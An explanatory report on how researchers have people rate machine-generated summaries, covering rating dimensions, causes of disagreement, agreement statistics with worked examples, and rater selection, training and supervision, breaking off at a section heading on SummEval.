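# Human rating of machine-generated summaries: training raters, combining several ratings and asking raters to justify them

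## What is being rated, and how is agreement measured?

Automatic summarization means using a computer program to shorten a text while keeping its main content. Today the program is usually a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers ask people to read and score the summaries, then use the scores to decide which system is better and to test automatic judges, which are programs that score summaries in place of people. This report calls the people who score summaries *raters*, though papers often call them annotators. An *item* is one thing to rate, usually a source document with one summary of it. A *protocol* is the full procedure: who rates, after what training, with which questions, and how the researchers combine the answers.

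Two raters who read the same summary often score it differently. Researchers have tried to reduce this disagreement by training raters, collecting several ratings for each summary, and asking raters where an error is or why a summary fails. The strongest evidence for these methods comes from controlled comparisons, in which one group of raters uses the method and another does not, so a difference in agreement has few other explanations. Before-and-after comparisons without a control group are weaker evidence because raters also improve with practice. Many published figures come from studies that used a method and reported how well their raters agreed, with no comparison to show whether the method made a difference.

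### From a summary to a score

Suppose a rater receives this short news item:

> The Harwick town council voted 5–4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane swimming pool in March. An engineer told the meeting that repairing the roof would cost £2.1 million. Councillor Dana Reeve, who voted against the closure, said the nearest other pool is 14 miles away. The council will run a free bus to it on Saturdays until September.

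A program has produced this summary:

> Harwick's council voted unanimously to close the Mill Lane pool because repairing its roof would cost £2.1 million. Residents will get a free bus to another pool. The Mill Lane pool is the one that the council will close.

*Faithfulness*, also called factual consistency, is whether the source states or implies everything in the summary. This summary is unfaithful because it calls a 5–4 vote unanimous. *Relevance*, or saliency, is whether the summary selects the important content. This one does, since the closure and the repair bill are the main news. *Completeness* is whether the summary covers all the key points. This one leaves out the closing date and doesn't say that the bus runs only on Saturdays and stops in September. *Coherence* is how well the sentences fit together, and it suffers here because the last sentence repeats the first. *Fluency*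 is whether each sentence is grammatical and well worded, and all of these are.

Studies define these dimensions differently. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two tax-law experts rated summaries of Italian tax judgments produced by a DeepSeek model. The study's "correctness" criterion is close to faithfulness, while its "form" criterion combines coherence, readability and legal terminology. An agreement figure for "form" is therefore not comparable with another team's figure for fluency.

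Answer formats also vary. A yes/no question is the simplest, but it doesn't distinguish a summary with one wrong word from one that is entirely made up. A *Likert scale*, an ordered set of scores, commonly 1 to 5, can distinguish them if raters agree on what each score means. In a pairwise choice, the rater picks the better of two summaries of the same source; in a ranking, the rater orders a longer list from best to worst. These comparisons don't require raters to agree on what a score means. However, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), they tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking text, whereas ratings on a scale preserve finer differences between people's views.

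One current method combines rating scales with ranking. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), each rater saw a source with six unlabelled summaries in random order, one written by a person and five by models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The rater scored every summary on four dimensions and then ranked all six, with no ties. To give the scores a fixed meaning, the team described 1, 3 and 5 in words and left 2 and 4 for cases in between.

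| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Misses most key points | Has the most important points, lacks several secondary details | Has all major points and the key supporting details |
| Faithfulness | Several claims are wrong or impossible to verify | Mostly accurate, with one or two imprecise or weakly supported statements | Every claim is accurate and has support |
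| Coherence | Hard to follow: bad grammar, disorder or unclear references | Readable, with some awkward transitions or small grammatical slips | Well structured, grammatical and natural throughout |
| Conciseness | Very repetitive or padded | Some redundancy | No repetition, padding or digression |

Informativeness here covers both relevance and completeness, and coherence includes fluency. On this form the pool summary would probably get a 3 for faithfulness, though a rater who thinks the vote was all that mattered might score it lower. Rating each dimension separately also shows differences that one overall score would hide. Human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT-5.4's and Claude's on coherence.

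### Why raters disagree

Suppose one rater gives the pool summary 5 for faithfulness and another gives it 2. At least four different things could have caused the disagreement, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

The rater who gave the 5 may have been careless. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of data annotation and interviewed ten researchers who had done it. The interviewees attributed most mistakes to fatigue or to shortcuts such as judging by keywords, and seldom to bad faith. A protocol can remove most carelessness through the usual remedies of retraining raters, giving them feedback or dropping them from the study.

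Unclear instructions produce the same split between two attentive people. The pool summary uses the word "because", but the source only mentions the vote and the repair bill together, without connecting them. Unless the instructions state whether an obvious inference counts as faithful, each rater will decide alone. Outside knowledge causes the same problem. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a golf report in which Jack Nicklaus wears "a green jacket" and a summary that says he won the Masters Tournament. A rater who follows golf will think the source fully supports the summary, while one who doesn't will think the win was invented. In the paper's sample of 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and other models, about 9% depended on outside knowledge in this way.

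Research teams differ on whether raters may use outside knowledge. Liu and colleagues let raters consult credible references for general knowledge that the source takes for granted. Zhou, You and colleagues (2026), in *LOOMSUM*, a study of summaries of financial reports, told raters to use only the supplied evidence. Ding and colleagues instead added a label for the disputed sentences, which raters assign by answering a short series of yes/no questions: does the sentence state a fact, does the document support it, and if not, does the document together with outside knowledge support it? Clearer instructions can remove much of the disagreement between raters on this point, whichever rule a team picks.

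Sometimes raters disagree because the summary itself is ambiguous. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) quotes a summary that mentions "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is unfaithful to its source if this means that Trump commented on both subjects, but faithful if "Brexit" is read as a separate event. Raters who each notice a different reading will disagree however good they are, and no rule about evidence can prevent that. A protocol can only give them a way to report that there are two readings.

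A rater can also be careful, understand the instructions and still miss an error. "Unanimously" is easy to check against a four-sentence source, but the financial reports behind *LOOMSUM* average about 35,000 tokens (word fragments), and a wrong figure can be hard to spot in a text that long. Ding and colleagues found that locating the relevant passage took raters more time than any other part of the work, so they built a tool that highlights likely passages. Zhou and colleagues gave raters the retrieved tables and paragraphs with each claim. Such help should reduce missed errors, but if the search tool fails to find the decisive passage, all the raters may miss the same error.

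The remaining disagreement comes from real differences in taste. These are rare in judgments about a vote count but common in judgments about relevance, where one resident thinks the narrow vote is the story and another cares about the bus. Xu and colleagues hold that variation of this kind "cannot and should not be eliminated", while Harvey and colleagues list better instructions among the remedies for subjectivity. The two positions are closer than they look. A rule that "closing dates are always key points" will increase agreement, but by replacing the raters' view of what matters with the researchers'. That is fine for a study of whether summaries follow a house style, but in a study of what readers find useful, it removes the opinions the study is meant to measure.

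The share of disagreement due to each cause is hard to estimate for summaries. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two collections in which people compared chatbot answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. Choosing between chatbot answers leaves more room for taste than judging faithfulness does, so these proportions probably don't apply to faithfulness ratings, but they are a reason not to treat every outlying rating as a mistake. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) notes that where several answers are legitimate, a careless rater is hard to tell from one with an unusual opinion.

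*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) points out that the statistics below don't separate the causes of disagreement. A low value is compatible with sloppy raters, vague guidelines or honest differences. Having raters score some items twice helps a little. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes random disagreement, caused by passing inattention or fatigue, from systematic disagreement, caused by things like an ambiguous rulebook or a rater's stable leanings. If a rater contradicts their own earlier score, inattention is a plausible cause. If they repeat the score and still differ from a colleague, the cause is more likely systematic. Liu and colleagues duplicated 5% of their items for such a check. The practice is very unusual. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting it, among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing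 research.

### Percent agreement, kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the raters give the same answer. It takes no account of luck. Two people who each pass nine summaries in ten at random, without reading any, will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, for two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa compares the observed agreement between two raters (Po) with the agreement expected by chance from how often each rater uses each answer (Pe). It is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters.

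Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average difference between ratings of the same item. De is the average difference between any two ratings, regardless of item. Alpha works with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. On an ordered scale, it can also treat a 1 and a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 and a 5, which plain kappa cannot do.

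Now take 100 summaries and two raters who pass or fail each one.

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Rater A fails | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 summaries, so Po is 0.92. Each passes 94% and fails 6%, so Pe is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. For alpha, Do is 0.08. The 200 pooled ratings are 188 passes and 12 fails, so by the two-category formula in *RedactionBench* (2026), De is 2 × 188 × 12 / (200 × 199) = 0.113. Alpha is 1 − 0.08 / 0.113, which is also about 0.29.

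Kappa is low here because failures are rare. When both raters pass nearly every summary, chance alone yields 88.7% agreement, and the raters' actual agreement is only 3.3 points higher, out of a possible 11.3. If the same eight disagreements had occurred in a set where both raters passed 46 summaries and both failed 46, Pe would be 0.5 and kappa 0.84.

Rarity also makes kappa jumpy. If two of the eight split summaries had been joint failures, one taken from each rater's side, kappa would be 0.54. If the two joint failures had been splits, again one on each side, agreement would still be 90% and kappa would be −0.05. *Exposía* (2026) describes this in the rating of student writing, where a handful of failing marks, given by different raters to different texts, can push alpha to zero or below. Park, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *MARCH*, a set of ambiguous questions with model-generated answers,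 report 98.9% average agreement on one yes/no check and a Fleiss' kappa of −0.006, because nearly every answer was "yes". (The paper's main text gives 0.95 for what appears to be the same check, so the case is better as an illustration of the arithmetic than as a finding.)

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) sets out both sides. Kilem Gwet objects that Pe treats every rating as a possible guess, which is unrealistic when raters mostly read the text. Helena Kraemer and co-authors reply that high reliability is hard to reach with any measurement when the items are very similar. Gwet's coefficients estimate chance agreement differently, and his formula gives about 0.91 for the table above. *From Judgments to Issues* uses his version for ordered scales, on the grounds that kappa falls sharply when ratings cluster at one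 end of the scale.

The right measure of agreement depends on what the ratings are for. Both raters in the table report a 94% pass rate, so their disagreements matter little to a study that only needs the pass rate. A study that needs to know *which* summaries are bad has a serious problem, because at least one rater failed ten summaries but both raters failed only two of them. This weak agreement on failures shows in the kappa of 0.29 but not in the 92% raw agreement.

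The effect also complicates comparisons over time. Suppose two raters independently catch 70% of bad summaries and wrongly fail 3% of good ones. If 30% of the summaries are bad, the raters agree on 83% of them all, and kappa is 0.53. If a better system produces only 5% bad summaries, agreement rises to 92% but kappa drops to 0.36, even though the raters are just as skilled. Ding and colleagues put the rate of unfaithful sentences at about 6% even for leading models such as GPT-5, so low prevalence is now normal in faithfulness ratings, and a kappa from 2020 is not directly comparable with one from 2026.

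### A case where the measures rank differently

In a study by Zhou and colleagues, three raters judged single claims from summaries of financial reports. Several systems produced the summaries, some of them built on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The raters scored each claim from 1 to 5 on up to three dimensions: whether its numbers match the source (numeric grounding), whether the source supports its interpretation (analysis support), and whether it connects the right number with the right explanation (relation consistency). The researchers measured agreement before any discussion among the raters.

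| Dimension | Claims | All three identical | All within one point | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric grounding | 167 | 69.5% | 76.0% | 0.595 |
| Analysis support | 171 | 71.9% | 75.4% | 0.479 |
| Relation consistency | 139 | 74.8% | 80.6% | 0.532 |

Raters agreed exactly most often on relation consistency and least often on numeric grounding, yet numeric grounding has the highest alpha. A likely reason is that scores for numeric grounding spread more widely over the scale, which raises De, so the same amount of disagreement lowers alpha less. A team choosing which question to keep would reach opposite conclusions depending on which column it used.

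The middle columns show that allowing a one-point difference adds only a few percentage points to agreement, so in more than three quarters of the claims with any disagreement, two raters were at least two points apart. Gaps that large seem more likely to come from missed errors or different readings of the claim than from small differences in how people use the scale. The study used its protocol without a comparison group, so these figures cannot show which part of the procedure helped.

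The same holds for Liu and colleagues, whose alphas run from 0.70 to 0.84 across five datasets. They calculated these after excluding raters whose scores had drifted too far from everyone else's, so some of the agreement comes from that filtering. They also sent reminders whenever alpha fell below 0.70.

### Cronbach's alpha and the verbal labels

Papers sometimes report Cronbach's alpha, which shares a Greek letter with Krippendorff's measure and not much else. It comes from psychological testing, where it shows whether the questions on a test rise and fall together. Applied to ratings, it treats each of k raters as a test question:

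Cronbach's alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the raters' variances / variance of the summed scores)

Suppose rater A gives four summaries scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rater B gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Cronbach's alpha is 1, its maximum, because B's score is always one point higher than A's. But the raters never give a summary the same score, so percent agreement is 0, Cohen's kappa is −0.23, and Krippendorff's alpha, with squared distances between scores, is 0.71. Consistency may be enough when the goal is only to rank systems and every rater scores every summary, but not when a score of 4 has to mean the same thing whoever gives it. Cronbach's alpha also rises with the number of raters, even if no pair agrees any better. If the scores of each pair correlate at 0.3 and all raters' scores vary equally, it is 0.56 for three raters and 0.81 for ten.

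Many papers describe their coefficient with a word, such as "substantial" for agreement from 0.61 to 0.80. The scale comes from a 1977 article by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called its divisions arbitrary. On their scale, agreement between the two imaginary raters above drops from "moderate" to "fair" only because the summaries improved. Harvey and colleagues find no settled threshold for good agreement, and they cite a review that counted 22 published coefficients, many of them mathematically equivalent. Most of the researchers they interviewed computed agreement and aimed for a high value. Several granted that high agreement does not make the ratings correct, but felt that outsiders would not accept the data without it.

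## How are raters selected and trained?

A research team can get better ratings by choosing people who already judge summaries well or by training the people it has. Most protocols do both, in roughly the same order. Candidates read written guidelines, study examples with explained ratings and take a qualification test. Those who pass rate a small batch in a *pilot round*, a trial run of the task, and get individual feedback. The researchers then rewrite any guidelines that confused raters in the pilot, retest the raters on new items and keep checking them during the main study. Because teams use these steps together, high agreement at the end rarely shows which steps helped, or whether the team just stopped employing people who disagreed.

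### Guidelines and worked examples

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few raters and discussed disagreements with them before drafting instructions for a larger group. For scoring single summaries from 1 to 7, the instructions defined four dimensions, described the scores 1, 4 and 7 in words, and showed several Reddit summaries with the researchers' own scores and reasons. A list of frequently asked questions covered the points that had confused the first few raters.

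Under the accuracy rule, anything in the summary that the post contradicts or doesn't mention, however small, limits the score to 5 out of 7, and a substantial error brings it down to 4. The false "unanimously" in the Harwick pool summary therefore rules out a 6 or a 7, and raters mainly have to decide whether the error is substantial. For news articles, the team asked raters to care less about how smoothly the sentences flowed, because the human-written reference summaries had started out as bullet points and raters would otherwise have marked them down. A rater trained on Reddit posts would have needed some retraining to score news.

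*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) uses interactive worked examples. Candidates answer a question about a sample summary, then see the correct answer with an explanation. Afterwards they have to restate the instructions in their own words. Neither paper compares raters who saw such examples with raters who didn't, so the case for worked examples rests mostly on common sense.

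### From 200 candidates to 12

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a test could find good raters before a study begins, so that researchers would not pay for ratings they later discard. They recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and admitted only people in the United States with more than 1,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of at least 99%.

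Each candidate read three documents with one summary each and answered six yes/no questions about every summary, on whether it was understandable, free of repetition, grammatical, coherent and faithful, and whether it captured the most important information. The researchers compared these 18 answers with their own. The last document also contained an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

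Of 200 candidates, 62 failed the attention check and another 112 made too many mistakes. That left 26, of whom eight answered everything correctly and 18 made one mistake. The test paid $1, or $2 an hour by the paper's calculation, so low pay may explain some of the inattention. Average agreement on the test rose from an alpha of 0.25 to 0.41 once the researchers excluded those who had failed the attention check. Carelessness therefore caused a good part of the disagreement, but people who passed the check still disagreed a lot.

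The test is strict. A candidate with a 90% chance of matching the researchers on each answer, independently of the others, has a 45% chance of making at most one mistake in 18. At 80% per answer, the chance is 10%. The test therefore separates better candidates from worse ones, but it also rejects more than half of those who would match the researchers on 90% of answers.

The 26 then moved on to an endurance stage of ten jobs. In each job, the rater saw one article and four summaries by different models, and scored each summary from 1 to 10 for relevance. The researchers chose relevance because it is the most subjective of the six dimensions. A job took about five minutes. Seven people never started and seven quit before finishing, which left 12. The whole search cost $514, or about $43 for each rater found.

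Raters passed this stage by finishing it, whatever their scores. One of the 12 submitted most of the jobs in less time than people usually need to read the article, and without this person the group's alpha would have been 0.454 instead of 0.396. The length of the stage served a statistical purpose, because the whole confidence interval for kappa lay above zero only at 32 ratings per person. With 20 to 28 ratings, the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.44, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the raters were scoring at random.

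Eight of the 12 later did a different task, in which they compared four summaries with a reference summary. They scored from 1 to 5 how much of each summary's content appeared in the reference, and how much of the reference's content appeared in the summary. The researchers gave the same task to 276 MTurk workers who had not taken the test, and to eight people from CloudResearch, a platform that helps researchers find good raters.

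| Task | Raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, 1–10 | 4 with no mistakes on the test | 0.443 |
| Relevance, 1–10 | 8 with one mistake | 0.358 |
| Relevance, 1–10 | All 12 | 0.396 |
| Relevance, 1–10 | 3 researchers from outside the project | 0.201 |
| Overlap with a reference, 1–5 | 8 of the 12 | 0.534 |
| Overlap with a reference, 1–5 | 8 from CloudResearch | 0.513 |
| Overlap with a reference, 1–5 | 276 untested MTurk workers | 0.080 |

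The paper stresses that the MTurk raters agreed with each other more than the outside researchers did. The best pair of MTurk raters reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, compared with only 0.268 for the best pair of researchers. That comparison is biased towards the MTurk group, because its 12 raters form 66 pairs and the three researchers form only three, and the highest of 66 kappas will usually exceed the highest of three. Alpha, which is calculated from everyone's scores, was still higher for the MTurk raters, at 0.396 against 0.201. The researchers may have held more developed and more varied views about what matters in an article.

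The large gap between 0.534 and 0.080 is the closest thing here to a controlled comparison of selected and unselected raters. But the team didn't assign people to the groups at random, and the groups differed in several ways. The selected raters had passed the test, worked through its training examples and shown that they would finish a long job. They had also each done all 30 comparison jobs, while the untested workers had done about two. The CloudResearch result suggests that general diligence accounts for most of the gap, because CloudResearch raters reached 0.513 without Zhang and colleagues' test or its training examples.

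High agreement did not make these ratings correct. On a random sample of 50 questions, the researchers compared the selected raters' median scores with those of a group of experts. They report a rank correlation of 0.03 (95% interval −0.61 to 0.65), where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.08 for CloudResearch raters and 0.83 for OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper concludes that the intervals are too wide to determine how well the human raters matched the experts. The scores for all 50 questions, printed in its appendix, give a correlation of about 0.33. The published 0.03 may therefore be based on fewer questions, since about ten questions would produce an interval that wide.

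Even 0.33 is low for raters who had done so well on a test, and some of their individual scores are hard to defend. One summary reads "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight," while its reference is about chief executives who don't speak to the press. When asked how much of the summary appears in the reference, the selected raters gave a median score of 5 out of 5 and the experts gave 1. Another pair of sentences, about newborn red pandas, differs only in saying "on" or "in" the Isle of Man, yet the raters' median was 2 and the experts' was 5. The qualification test included no questions about overlap between two summaries, so it could not have caught people who misunderstood that question. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a separate check of correctness.

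### Practice against gold ratings

*Gold ratings* are ratings that researchers or experts fix in advance to measure trainees against. The Google dataset *SEAHORSE* (2023) used them to train raters for 96,645 summaries in six languages, written by language models (T5, mT5 and PaLM) and by people. The raters were full-time employees who answered six questions about each summary with "yes", "no" or "unsure". They first read detailed instructions in English, with good and bad examples in the language they would be rating. Then they rated 20 to 30 summaries from a set of 109 with gold ratings. Those who did well started work. The others received feedback and rated another 10 to 20, repeating both steps as often as necessary.

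To measure agreement, the team collected two extra ratings for a subset of the summaries. Pairs of raters gave the same answer 82% of the time.

| Question | Agreement between pairs | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible? | 93% | 0.49 |
| Free of repetition? | 97% | 0.87 |
| Grammatical? | 89% | 0.35 |
| Faithful to the article? | 73% | 0.47 |
| Captures the main ideas? | 68% | 0.40 |
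| Concise? | 72% | 0.41 |

The first three questions, which raters answered without seeing the article, raised the average. On faithfulness, main ideas and conciseness, agreement was about 70% even after training. Grammar had high raw agreement but the lowest alpha, probably because most of the summaries were grammatical. *SEAHORSE* trained all its raters, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how much of the agreement came from the training.

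In *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), a study outside summarization, raters looked for contradictions between peer reviews of the same scientific paper. After each rater had practised on 25 pairs of reviews, the researchers revised the guidelines and gave each rater feedback on their own mistakes. Two more training rounds followed, each with new pairs. New pairs matter because a trainee can do well on familiar ones by remembering the feedback. From the third round on, most raters matched the experts on at least 70% of the contradictions, and a match required both the right passage and the right intensity score.

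Training against gold ratings teaches raters to judge as the researchers who wrote them do. This is harmless when raters are checking facts, such as whether a summary misquotes a vote count. But on a question such as "does the summary capture the main ideas?", a trainee with a different but defensible view either learns the researchers' answer or keeps failing.

### Agreement thresholds

Some teams set a minimum level of agreement between raters, either instead of or in addition to a match with gold ratings. Shen and Wan (2023), in *OpinSummEval*, had two raters score 1,400 summaries of Yelp reviews from 14 systems, ranging from older programs that copy sentences out of the reviews to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. After a pilot round, the raters worked in batches. If Cohen's kappa on a batch fell below 0.61, where "substantial" agreement begins on Landis and Koch's scale, they had to rate that batch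 again in the next round. Between rounds they could refine the guidelines together, but the researchers forbade them to discuss the score for a particular summary.

The final kappas ranged from 0.78 for readability to 0.91 for coverage of the aspects that reviewers mostly discuss. The re-rating rule accounts for part of this agreement. Suppose two raters' kappa averages 0.55 and varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.10. If they re-rate every batch below 0.61 until it passes, the accepted batches will average about 0.67, even if the raters haven't improved. Shen and Wan's kappas are well above the cut-off, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. Practice and clearer guidelines probably helped too, and knowing that they had disagreed on a batch may also have helped the raters. Only the first-round kappas would show how well the two agreed before the rule took effect.

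*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model scores its own summary and then rewrites it. Three graduate students compared the first versions with the rewrites. Before the main study, they attended a training session, rated ten sample pairs and discussed the results. They could start only if their kappa on these exercises was above 0.70. During the study, one item in ten was a hidden attention check with an obvious right answer, and the rating form required at least 50 characters of justification for each choice. The students' final Krippendorff's alpha was 0.784.

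All three students met the threshold and passed every attention check, so the study can't show whether either measure would have kept out a poor rater. With only ten items, the kappa estimate is also imprecise. When there are two equally common answers, one disagreement in ten gives a kappa of 0.8 and two give 0.6, so a threshold of 0.70 allows only one disagreement. Two raters who agree on 80% of items in the long run would still pass 38% of the time, and two who agree on 90% would fail 26% of the time. Pooling several dimensions makes the estimate steadier, though a rater who misunderstands a summary on one dimension may well misjudge it on the others.

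The choice of practice items also affects kappa, which is lower for equally skilled raters when nearly all the summaries are good. A team that draws its practice items from a current model therefore has to add enough bad summaries. Otherwise it may reject competent people and learn little about whether the others can spot an error.

### A pilot that did not predict the main study

In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020) tested how well a neural model called BART could summarize the results of randomized controlled trials (RCTs). Experts had already reviewed the same trials and written conclusions, and the study's "factuality" score, from 1 to 5, measured whether a machine summary agreed with those conclusions. A physician co-author scored 50 summaries covering ten reviews. The team then hired three candidates with medical training through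 the freelancing site Upwork and gave them the same 50 summaries.

The team rejected two candidates who gave uniformly high scores, even to summaries that flatly contradicted the experts. The third candidate and the author reached a weighted kappa of 0.535 on factuality, the hardest question. Weighted kappa measures agreement and penalizes large differences in scores more than small ones. The author rechecked every factuality score on which they had differed and judged the differences reasonable. The team hired this candidate, a physician, who then rated 500 summaries covering 100 reviews for about $1,500.

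Afterwards the author scored summaries for ten more reviews as a second check. Exact agreement was still 80% on relevance and 68% on fluency, but on factuality kappa dropped to 0.04 and the author's scores averaged 1.62 points higher.

Several things could explain such a fall. The team had picked the best of three candidates on a small sample, where luck often contributes to the winner's result. The 50 pilot summaries also covered only ten reviews, too few to include every kind of difficulty. The most common disagreement arose when the human experts had found no reliable evidence for a treatment but hinted that it might help a little. The guidelines didn't specify whether a machine summary that mentioned only the lack of evidence should lose marks for leaving out the hint. If the ten pilot reviews contained few such cases, neither physician would have noticed this gap.

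The ratings were still of some use for comparing systems. The two physicians broadly agreed on which systems were better, and a consistently stricter rater lowers kappa without changing the ranking. Both gave higher average scores to a version of BART that marks the key passages in its input than to the same model without the marks. The averages were 3.46 and 2.92 from the hired physician, and 3.70 and 3.35 from the author, whose smaller sample left the difference short of statistical significance. The scores can't establish what share of the summaries is accurate, because the answer depends heavily on which physician did the scoring.

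This is one rater in one study, so it can't show how often pilot results are misleading. It suggests that a pilot is better for identifying people who can't or won't do the task than for ensuring that the others will keep agreeing. The second check came after the team had bought all the ratings. If the author had scored ten new reviews after the first hundred summaries, the team could have clarified the guidelines before buying the rest.

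### Checks during the work at OpenAI, 2019–2022

Over its early summarization projects, OpenAI put increasing effort into supervising raters as they worked. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), freelancers working for the data-labelling company Scale picked the best of four summaries. Scale mixed in benchmark questions that the researchers had already answered and kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability. The researchers estimated that a freelancer and a researcher would choose the same summary of a Reddit post 38% of the time, compared with 25% if they picked at random. At first the benchmark questions looked exactly like the real ones, but as training changed the model's writing style, it became possible to tell them apart.

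According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, raters in the company's earlier project had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought average, which lowered the quality of the trained models. In response, the company hired about 80 contractors for its next project and paid them by the hour, however many summaries they rated, which removed the incentive to rush. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, new raters compared pairs of summaries from a shared set and, for some pairs, immediately saw which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The company kept those who met a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

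The checks continued after the real work began. Before seeing the original post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which brought out ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a common pool, so the team could measure agreement and show raters where they had differed from others. Raters could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours and sometimes in video calls, and the company fired the weakest performers.

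The researchers also worried that raters' standards might shift over the months, so they kept including comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one unchanging model, and tracked how often raters preferred the model's. A change in that rate would have meant that the raters' standards had shifted, but it stayed roughly constant. This method takes little work and needs no gold ratings, but it can't reveal a mistake that raters have made from the start.

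On summaries from one of the models, raters chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time (±2 points), while two researchers agreed 73% of the time (±4 points). Across raters and types of comparison, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% to 85%. If trained raters agree with the researchers about as often as the researchers agree with each other, more training towards the researchers' view can do little to raise agreement. The 77% is also partly due to selection, because people who disagreed with the researchers too often had failed the training or lost the job.

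The rise from 38% to 77% does not isolate the effect of training. Picking one of two summaries is easier than picking one of four, and the 2020 figure leaves out comparisons in which either person had no preference. The company had also changed how it recruited and paid people.

One of the project's results counts against very strict selection. The team used the raters' choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which summary people will prefer. The model was no more accurate when the team left out choices by raters who agreed less with the researchers. A program that learns from tens of thousands of choices can average out a lot of noise, but a study with a few hundred summaries and one rater for each may not be able to.

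Later OpenAI projects adapted this approach. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often wrote detailed comments on a colleague's work, and the colleague could reply. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which covered many tasks besides summarization, added a screening test before the raters' training. The raters who produced the model's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired to test whether the model would also suit people who had not helped to train it, agreed 77.3% of the time, so longer involvement in the project evidently wasn't necessary for good agreement.

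Researchers still check on raters mid-study. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), five raters divided citizens' contributions to public consultations into labelled segments. After a third of the work, four of them met to discuss difficulties, methods and some contributions that two raters had labelled very differently. The fifth couldn't attend and got a report instead. The raters' average disagreement about segment boundaries then fell from 0.10 to 0.08, on a measure where 0 is perfect agreement, and their mean accuracy on the labels rose from 0.64 to 0.66. These changes are small, and without a control group, they may be due to practice rather than the meeting.

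### Trained against untrained raters

To separate the effect of training from that of removing weak raters, an experiment could randomly assign candidates to training or no training, keep all of them regardless of their scores, and compare agreement in the two groups when they rate the same new summaries. Expert answers for some of the summaries would show whether training also improved accuracy. Searches found no such experiment from 2025 or 2026.

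*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a before-and-after study on a different task. Its 25 raters, who included psychologists, teachers, parents and teenagers, looked for techniques of social influence in AI-generated dialogues. After a training session on the definitions, they each labelled 30 dialogues in a week, another 174 or 175 over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

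The raters' average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 minutes to 5.9, and they felt more competent, but their agreement barely changed, with alpha rising from 0.319 to 0.327. The researchers held a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues but deliberately used no dialogue as an example, so raters didn't learn how they should have labelled a particular case. The study therefore provides little evidence about training with individual feedback, but it suggests that practice alone can raise raters' confidence without making them agree more, at least on a task this subjective.

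Published studies that trained their raters are hard to compare with studies that didn't, partly because many papers don't say which they did. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved over the period, but papers still often left out training, agreement figures and raters' language proficiency. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate long machine-written texts, found that 22% of papers described any procedure for ensuring rating quality, such as training or a pilot round.

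## Does discussing disagreements improve ratings?

Many teams also try to reduce disagreement after raters have scored the summaries. Each rater first scores every summary alone. The researchers then pick out the summaries whose scores lie far apart, and the raters judge these again after seeing each other's scores or discussing them. Agreement rises, often by a lot, but part of the rise follows automatically from the procedure. The published studies of summaries also compare the same raters before and after, without a control group.

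### The second round in SummEval

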